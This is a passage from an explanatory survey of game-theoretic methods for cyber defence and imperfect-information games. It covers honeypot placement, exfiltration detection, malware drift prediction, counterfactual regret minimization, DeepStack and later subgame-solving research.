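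In every game of this type, however long, the value is a convex function of the defender's belief about the state. An attacker who sees the state can choose the best reply in each state separately. Any fixed strategy of the defender therefore guarantees a certain result in each state, and its overall guarantee is the average of these results weighted by the belief, which is a linear function of the belief. The defender picks the strategy with the highest guarantee at the current belief, and the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. If the attacker did not know the state, one reply would have to serve for several states and the argument would not hold.

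Because the value is a convex function of the belief, solving the game at one belief can tighten the bounds at many others. The algorithm keeps a lower bound made of the lines it has found so far, and an upper bound made by drawing straight lines between beliefs whose values it has already bounded from above. Suppose that in the two-machine example it starts with the line for "inspect A" and the value 1 at the two certain beliefs. At p = 1/4, the lower bound is 1/4 and the upper bound is 1. Solving the game there adds the line for "inspect B", and both bounds become 3/4. The new line also raises the lower bound at every other p below 1/2, and the new point lowers the upper bound everywhere between p = 0 and p = 1.

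In longer games, the algorithm solves a small one-turn game at each belief it visits:

value of a belief = min over the attacker's plans, max over the defender's moves, of (expected reward this turn + γ × expected value of the next belief)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of the next belief is unknown, so the algorithm substitutes one of the bounds, which turns the small game into a linear program.

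The search starts from the defender's initial belief. It solves the small game there, then moves to the next belief at which the gap between the bounds most exceeds a tolerance. It repeats this until no gap exceeds the tolerance, then returns along the same path and tightens the bounds again at every belief. The tolerance grows with each turn because errors further in the future matter less. With γ = 0.95, the error allowed after 20 turns is 2.8 times the error allowed at the start. The algorithm repeats such searches until the gap at the initial belief is small enough, and Horák and his co-authors proved that it always reaches that point.

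They demonstrated the 2017 version only in simulation, on three kinds of game: chasing an evader, patrolling, and searching for an intruder.

Assuming that the attacker sees everything protects the defender because the games are zero-sum, so any result the defender can guarantee against such an attacker also holds against one who sees less. But the defender may miss a better result that depends on the attacker's uncertainty, and Horák points out that in some games exploiting the opponent's uncertainty is the only way to win. Under this assumption, a decoy left in place for a week cannot fool the attacker, and only the defender's latest move can be a surprise. The assumption therefore suits decoys that the defender can keep moving better than it suits lasting deception.

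Horák also studied games in which neither side sees everything, but only those in which players cannot use private information to improve their beliefs. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) addresses the general case and cites the Prague algorithm.

### Following an intruder through a network

Once inside a network, an intruder usually moves from machine to machine towards a valuable target, a tactic called lateral movement. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game in which the attacker chooses a path to the target each turn while the defender places a decoy on one link. An attacker who crosses that link incurs an extra penalty and sets off an alarm, but keeps the machines taken so far and can choose a new path. The defender can then move the decoy.

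The state of this game is the set of machines the attacker controls, so each extra machine doubles the number of states. With 11 machines there are up to 513 states, and with 17 there are up to 32,769. The original algorithm needs a probability for each state, and ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks.

The new version instead stores, for each machine, the probability that the attacker controls it. This loses information about which machines the attacker controls together. If two machines each have a probability of 1/2, the attacker may always control both or neither, or may always control exactly one. The algorithm assumes whichever combination is best for the attacker, so it never overestimates the value for the defender. This value remains convex, so the same kind of search still works.

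On 17-machine networks, the new version used less than 1 gigabyte of memory. Horák and colleagues could check its accuracy only on networks of 5 to 10 machines, where the original algorithm still worked. In 100 random networks of each size, the loss was at most about 1%. Nobody knows whether it stays that small on larger networks, where the method is most useful. The proof that the original algorithm converges assumes that later rewards count for less, but in this game they don't. Horák and colleagues still expect it to converge because the attacker must eventually reach the target.

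The number of possible paths is another obstacle, so in his thesis Horák applies the double oracle method to the paths and decoy positions in the small game at each belief. He acknowledges that the compact version is not guaranteed to find a nearly optimal solution.

The experiments used randomly generated networks and simulated attackers. Even 17 machines is far fewer than a company network has. In *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues (2024) still described scalability in large networks as a significant challenge for such methods and proposed using a reduced attack graph. Charles Kamhoua co-authored both this paper and the 2019 one.

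### Detecting data theft

Decoys help only if the attacker touches them. Defenders can also monitor ordinary traffic for anything unusual, but an attacker who knows how the detector works can steal little enough data to go unnoticed. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020), a joint paper with Avast, models this as a zero-sum game. The defender sets the probability of an inspection for each observation, within a fixed limit on false alarms. The attacker knows these probabilities and chooses how much data to take.

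If the defender can see exactly what the attacker did, the formula for guarding targets applies again. The defender inspects an action worth R to the attacker with probability 1 − V/R, where V is the attacker's expected gain, or not at all if R is below V. Suppose the attacker gains 1 per megabyte. With V = 20, the defender inspects 60% of 50-megabyte uploads and 80% of 100-megabyte ones. If legitimate users upload 50 megabytes in 5% of hours, 100 in 1% and very little otherwise, the defender raises a false alarm in 3.8% of hours. If false alarms are allowed in up to 5% of hours, the defender can inspect more often and reduce V to about 9. The algorithm finds the lowest possible V by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

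In practice, the defender often sees only the total of what the thief and the legitimate user have uploaded. Petrova and colleagues compare two methods for this harder case. One divides the possible observations into a grid and solves a linear program. The other trains a neural network in rounds. In each round, this second method estimates the attacker's best response to the current detector, then adjusts the detector to catch that response more often while penalising excess false alarms.

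| Features observed | Grid steps per feature | Linear program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 s | 3,241 s |
| 3 | 12 | 248 s | 4,782 s |
| 5 | 4 | 1,886 s | 5,935 s |
| 10 | – | unfinished after 24 hours | 12,571 s |

The linear program is much faster than the neural network with one or two features and gives similar results. With more features, its grid has to be so coarse that the attacker can exploit it. The neural network then produces better detectors, though without a guarantee that they are optimal.

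Petrova and colleagues also used 20,000 real, anonymised queries to the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses and thieves can use to smuggle out data. With false alarms limited to 5%, the attacker's best expected score, a rough measure of the amount of data stolen, was 58.75 against the neural network and 85.83 against the best of four standard detectors. The result shows that the neural network is harder for a well-informed opponent to exploit. But the attacker was a computer search over 30,000 possible actions, so the result does not show how many actual thefts the detector would catch.

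### Malware that changes over time

Malware authors also adapt. Some submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise them until no tool flags them. *Concept drift* is the gradual change in data that makes a trained classifier less accurate, and *Trident* (2026) still describes it as a pervasive problem in malware detection. The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier regularly on new files, but experts must label those files, which is slow and expensive.

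In their 2024 paper with Avast, Bošanský and colleagues tried to predict the changes instead. They used a public dataset covering one million Windows files, along with 3.68 million files that Avast had seen between July and December 2019. On the Avast files, classifiers trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malware in October, while those trained in September caught more than 95%. The researchers therefore compared their methods with a classifier that they retrained for every new period. Some earlier studies had used one that was never retrained, which is much easier to beat.

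One method was adversarial training, which alters the measured features of known malware just enough to fool the classifier and then trains the classifier on the altered examples. These examples need not correspond to working programs. The other method used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Bošanský and colleagues trained these networks to reproduce how each family of malware had changed from one period to the next, then applied the same changes to recent files. They also applied changes from one family to others, because malware authors copy each other's techniques.

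Adversarial training made the classifiers better at resisting artificial attacks but did little to help them detect real future malware. For the 21 malware families in each collection that changed most, it lowered detection by 0.6 percentage points on the public data and raised it by 0.6 on Avast's. Training on the predicted examples raised detection by an average of 1.3 points on the public data and 3.2 on Avast's, and by 13 points in the best week. Training on actual future files, which is possible only in an experiment, would have raised it by 5.9 and 7 points, so the predictions achieved between a fifth and half of the possible improvement.

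The worst case for a classifier was a poor prediction of what malware authors did next, and their past behaviour predicted it better. This is a reason for caution about the group's other network models, most of which assume that the attacker finds the best response to the defence.

The study comes closer to practice than the decoy models because the files and the changes in them were real. But it tested the methods only on stored data, and the successful method used only 100 of the 2,381 available features to keep the computation manageable. In the last week of the Avast data, the method also produced three times as many false alarms as ordinary retraining, which is a serious drawback for an antivirus program that runs on millions of computers.

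## Reasoning during play when information is hidden

The patrols and decoy plans described so far are mostly complete strategies, which a computer works out before the defender acts. Computing a complete strategy in advance is impossible in the largest games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so a program has to work out its moves as it plays. Many such programs rely on *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and three colleagues at the University of Alberta published in 2007.

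### Learning from regret

In CFR, a program plays against itself for many rounds. After each round, it calculates how much more each action would have earned than the mixture it played. It adds this difference, the action's *regret*, to a running total for that action. In the next round, it chooses each action that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total.

If the guard and the attacker both start by choosing between target A, worth 3, and target B, worth 1, with a fair coin toss, the guard loses 1 on average. Standing at A would have lost it 0.5 and standing at B 1.5, so its regrets are +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and in round 2 it stands at A. The attacker would have gained 1.5 at A and 0.5 at B, so it also goes to A and gains nothing. It would have gained 1 at B, so in round 3 it goes there half the time. The two sides keep reacting to each other like this, but their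 average strategies over all rounds approach the equilibrium, in which the guard stands at A three times in four.

Lisý's lecture *Learning in extensive form games* (2017) gives the theorem behind this. If each player's average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from its average strategy to another.

In a game with many moves, CFR keeps separate totals at every information set:

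regret of action a = sum over positions h in the set of (probability that the opponent and chance lead to h) × (value of a at h − value of the current strategy at h)

The regret is called counterfactual because the probability of reaching an information set leaves out the player's own earlier moves, as if the player had been trying to get there. A player's overall regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at its information sets, so the program can limit overall regret by reducing each one separately. A faster version, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that did badly early on can be used again quickly.

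CFR had transformed computer poker before anyone applied it to security. In *Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games* (2016), Lisý, Davis and Bowling adapted CFR+ to games in which neither side sees the other's moves during play, such as a patrol and an intruder crossing the same map. On two security-inspired games, their adaptation needed a fifth of the computation used by linear programming and by methods that build up the game step by step, with a negligible loss of precision. All three researchers gave Alberta as their affiliation. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) extended CFR to strategies that must satisfy extra conditions, such as a limit on the defender's risk.

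### DeepStack

CFR has to go through the game tree repeatedly, so early poker programs first shrank the game. They treated similar situations as identical, which reduced the number of situations from 10^160 to about 10^14, and solved the smaller game in advance. The resulting strategies had serious weaknesses. Lisý and Michael Bowling devised a test that looks for a good reply to a program's strategy without planning any further bets. Four such programs each lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to it, while a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

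In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) used an approach they called *continual re-solving*. Before each move, the program solves only the part of the game that can still follow, plays one action, and discards the rest of the solution. To keep successive solutions consistent, it stores the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played, and a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each hand they could hold.

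Even the rest of a single hand is usually too large to solve, so DeepStack stops at a depth limit and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. Because the value of a position in poker depends on how the players reached it, the network takes as input the pot size, the public cards and the probability that each player holds each possible hand. It returns a value for every hand. The researchers trained the networks for the middle rounds on 11 million random poker situations. DeepStack also considers only a few bet sizes, which reduces each move to about 10 million decision points that it can solve in under five seconds on one graphics card.

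If the network's error is below ε and each solution uses T rounds of CFR, the method's exploitability is guaranteed to be below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The actual program leaves out some bet sizes, which voids this guarantee, so the evidence for its performance is experimental.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won an average of 0.49 big blinds per hand, and professionals consider 0.05 a sizeable margin. Only 11 players finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and finished slightly ahead of the eleventh. The organisers paid only the three best players, up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, so the others had little at stake. A method of testing for weaknesses that had beaten older programs lost to DeepStack, but a more sophisticated method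 might still find some.

DeepStack was primarily an Alberta project. All ten authors were affiliated there, and the two lead authors, Matej Moravčík and Martin Schmid, were also affiliated with Charles University in Prague. Lisý was the only author also affiliated with the Czech Technical University. Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in January 2017, shortly after the DeepStack matches. It used a technique similar to DeepStack's, but only near the end of each hand.

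### Why a program cannot search only from what it knows

A search for the best bet in poker has to include every hand the player could hold, given what both sides have seen, as well as every hand the opponent could hold. Kubíček and Lisý (2025) explain why in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*. The search also has to compute the opponent's replies. If the player has two kings and the search includes only positions with those kings, the simulated opponent in effect knows about them and would fold against bets that a real opponent would call.

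The search can still go wrong if it assumes the opponent has followed a particular strategy so far. If the guard assumes the attacker has played the equilibrium, both posts look equally good, so the search may recommend always standing at A, which leaves B open.

Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Bowling solved this problem in Alberta in 2014 with a *gadget game*. The method starts from a *blueprint*, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance, and adds a choice for the opponent at the start of the part being solved. The opponent can continue, or stop and take what it could have earned against the blueprint. If the guard's blueprint is the equilibrium, an attacker at either target can stop and take 3/4. Always standing at A is no longer a solution, because an attacker at B would continue and gain 1. The only strategy that gives neither attacker a reason to continue is to stand at A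 three-quarters of the time.

### When a safe solution is still a bad one

A gadget game guarantees only that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, so if the blueprint is poor, the new strategy can be poor too. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows this with a variant of Matching Pennies. The opponent secretly chooses heads or tails. The player then either guesses the choice, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or forfeits and loses 1. Forfeiting is always the worst option, but the blueprint in this example forfeits half the time and guesses heads otherwise.

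| Player's strategy | Result against heads | Result against tails | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint: forfeit or heads, equally often | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Always heads | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads or tails, equally often | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All four strategies solve the gadget game, because none does worse than the blueprint against either choice. The opponent can always stop, so the player loses nothing in the gadget game by continuing to forfeit. The alternative *max-margin* gadget selects the strategy with the largest guaranteed improvement. Here that is the strategy in the third row, which improves on the blueprint by 3/4 in both columns but is still exploitable.

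Kubíček and his co-authors instead assume that the opponent sometimes continues by mistake, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Forfeiting then lowers the player's expected payoff, so it cannot be part of a solution. How often to play heads or tails still depends on which mistakes are more likely. The researchers take these probabilities from the opponent's part of the blueprint.

They tested the idea on small versions of poker, Liar's dice and Goofspiel, a card game in which players make hidden bids for prizes. Their refinement reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases, although CFR needed more rounds to reach the refined solution. Assuming the opponent had followed the blueprint also worked well when the blueprint was weak, but less well as the blueprint improved. The refined method did about as well overall and kept the guarantee. It also helps explain why the DeepStack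 team got better results from the original gadget than from max-margin, which many researchers considered superior.

### Games with too many hidden possibilities

A poker player can hold only 1,326 different hands, so a program can consider them all. In games where the players keep making hidden moves, the possibilities multiply with every turn. One remedy is *abstraction*, which merges similar information sets and makes the player act the same way in all of them.

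In *Constructing Imperfect Recall Abstractions to Solve Large Extensive-Form Games* (2018), which led to a journal article in 2020, Čermák, Lisý and Bošanský present an algorithm that starts with a very coarse abstraction, which can even make a player forget its own earlier moves. The algorithm runs CFR+ on this abstraction, checks a sample of the original information sets, and splits merged sets where regret stays higher than it should in the full game. Čermák and his co-authors prove that this process approaches an equilibrium of the original game.

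In games with about 100,000 information sets, the algorithm needed between 0.9% and 2.4% of them to bring the two players' combined exploitability down to 0.05, while the double oracle method needed between 4% and 13%. This saves memory but not time. In a smaller pursuit game, the new algorithm used 38 megabytes and took 38 seconds, while double oracle used 1 gigabyte and took 19 seconds. The new algorithm still goes through the whole game tree in every round, so it cannot handle games in which that alone would take too long.

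Kubíček and Lisý's LAMIR, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, learns its abstraction from complete records of simulated games. During play it no longer needs the rules, because neural networks have learned three functions:

- The representation function turns what a player knows into a short list of numbers.
- The dynamics function takes both players' lists and their moves, and predicts the next lists, the reward and whether the game is over.
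- The legal-actions function predicts which moves are allowed.

Another part of the system sorts information sets with the same public information into a fixed number of groups. It can group them by their legal moves or by how a separately trained strategy would play them. At each turn, LAMIR uses the learned functions to build a small game tree from these groups, adds a gadget game and solves the result with CFR+.

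Kubíček and Lisý tested it on versions of Goofspiel in which some decisions have more than 10^18 possible hidden states. The opponent was a network trained with Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a method that had already produced an expert-level player of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. The network plays without searching.

| Grouping used by LAMIR | Wins with 10 cards | Wins with 13 cards | Wins with 15 cards |
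|---|---|---|---|
| By legal moves | 54% | 61% | 80% |
| By trained strategy | 62% | 58% | 62% |

LAMIR won more often than it lost in every version, but the 80% figure comes from one grouping in one version. The large tests covered only one kind of game and one opponent, and a high win rate does not rule out serious weaknesses against other opponents. LAMIR does not model chance events, such as dice rolls or cards dealt during play, so it does not suit poker. The usual guarantees for CFR also do not extend to LAMIR's abstractions of Battleship, Stratego or Fog-of-War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

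### Training during the game

The program in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) starts with a trained network as its blueprint and trains it further before each move, without building a tree. A second network generates hidden states that fit the information available to the program, and the program plays against itself from those states. A small temporary network makes the opponent's choice in the gadget game. After each game, the program restores the original network, because changes that help in one situation can harm play in others.

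The researchers also tried keeping the new strategy close to the blueprint instead of using a gadget. If the blueprint has exploitability ε and the penalty for moving away from it has strength η, exploitability after retraining on the whole game is at most ε + R√(4ε/η), where R is the largest payoff. This guarantee is weak, since the bound is 0.65 when ε = 0.02, R = 1 and η = 0.2, the strength used in the experiments. It also does not cover programs that, like this one, retrain separately at each move.

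In Battleship, the program with the extra training won more than 80% of games against a blueprint that had received the same additional computing time. In small games, where the researchers could measure exploitability, the training made weak blueprints much less exploitable but made the strongest ones for Goofspiel and a simple form of poker slightly more so. The researchers suggest that this happened because the training was too short and its estimates too noisy. A program already near equilibrium can improve only a little with such training and may get worse.

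Other groups produced the superhuman programs for the best-known hidden-information board games. Samuel Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos for Stratego, and Brian Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm built Obscuro for Fog-of-War chess. Ataraxos makes a single training step before each move. In the large games that Kubicek and colleagues tested, longer training worked better than a single step, and in Battleship a single step brought only marginal gains. But they compared the techniques using their own blueprints and did not play against Ataraxos. A future champion program might use their methods.

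### Exploiting weak opponents

All these programs are designed to find a strategy that is safe against any opponent, but such a strategy can win less than possible against a weak one. Suppose a guard infers from records that the thief always goes to target A. A guard who always stands there loses nothing if the inference is right, but loses 1 to a thief who knows the plan. If the guard thinks the inference is right with probability p and prepares for the worst otherwise, the expected loss from always guarding A is 1 − p. The equilibrium strategy has an expected loss of 3/4 in either case, so the guard should abandon it once p exceeds 1/4. Johanson and colleagues called this kind of compromise a *restricted Nash response*.

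In large games, a program can search only to a limited depth. Earlier methods could use a model of the opponent only up to that limit and assumed perfect play after it, so they did not account for the opponent's later mistakes. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) let each player choose at the limit from a short list of strategies for the rest of the game. In the branch where the program faces the known opponent, the method replaces the opponent's list with its predicted strategy and estimates the results by sampling.

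They first tried this on a version of Battleship with four squares and a single one-square ship. The opponent always shot at the top-left corner last, so hiding the ship there guaranteed a win. When the search covered only one or two of the opponent's moves, the older method scored 0.25, the same as equilibrium play, while the new one scored the maximum of 1. In a simple form of poker, the new method won 2.3 chips per game instead of 1 from an opponent who was passive in the first round and aggressive in the second. Against 1,000 random opponents, the gain was smaller, 2.54 instead of 2.48, because the method's advantage depends on mistakes late in the game.

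Safety was harder to achieve. The method finds the exact restricted Nash response if the lists include every strategy that could be useful, but even a medium-sized game of Battleship would need about 10^25 strategies. In the poker test, the program's list had only two strategies, and the method could not find an unexploitable one even when the researchers set it to give full priority to safety. On a 5×5 Battleship board, with more than 10^50 possible courses of play, it found the right hiding place for a ship, but in that test the program knew the opponent's strategy and did not need to guard against a stronger one.
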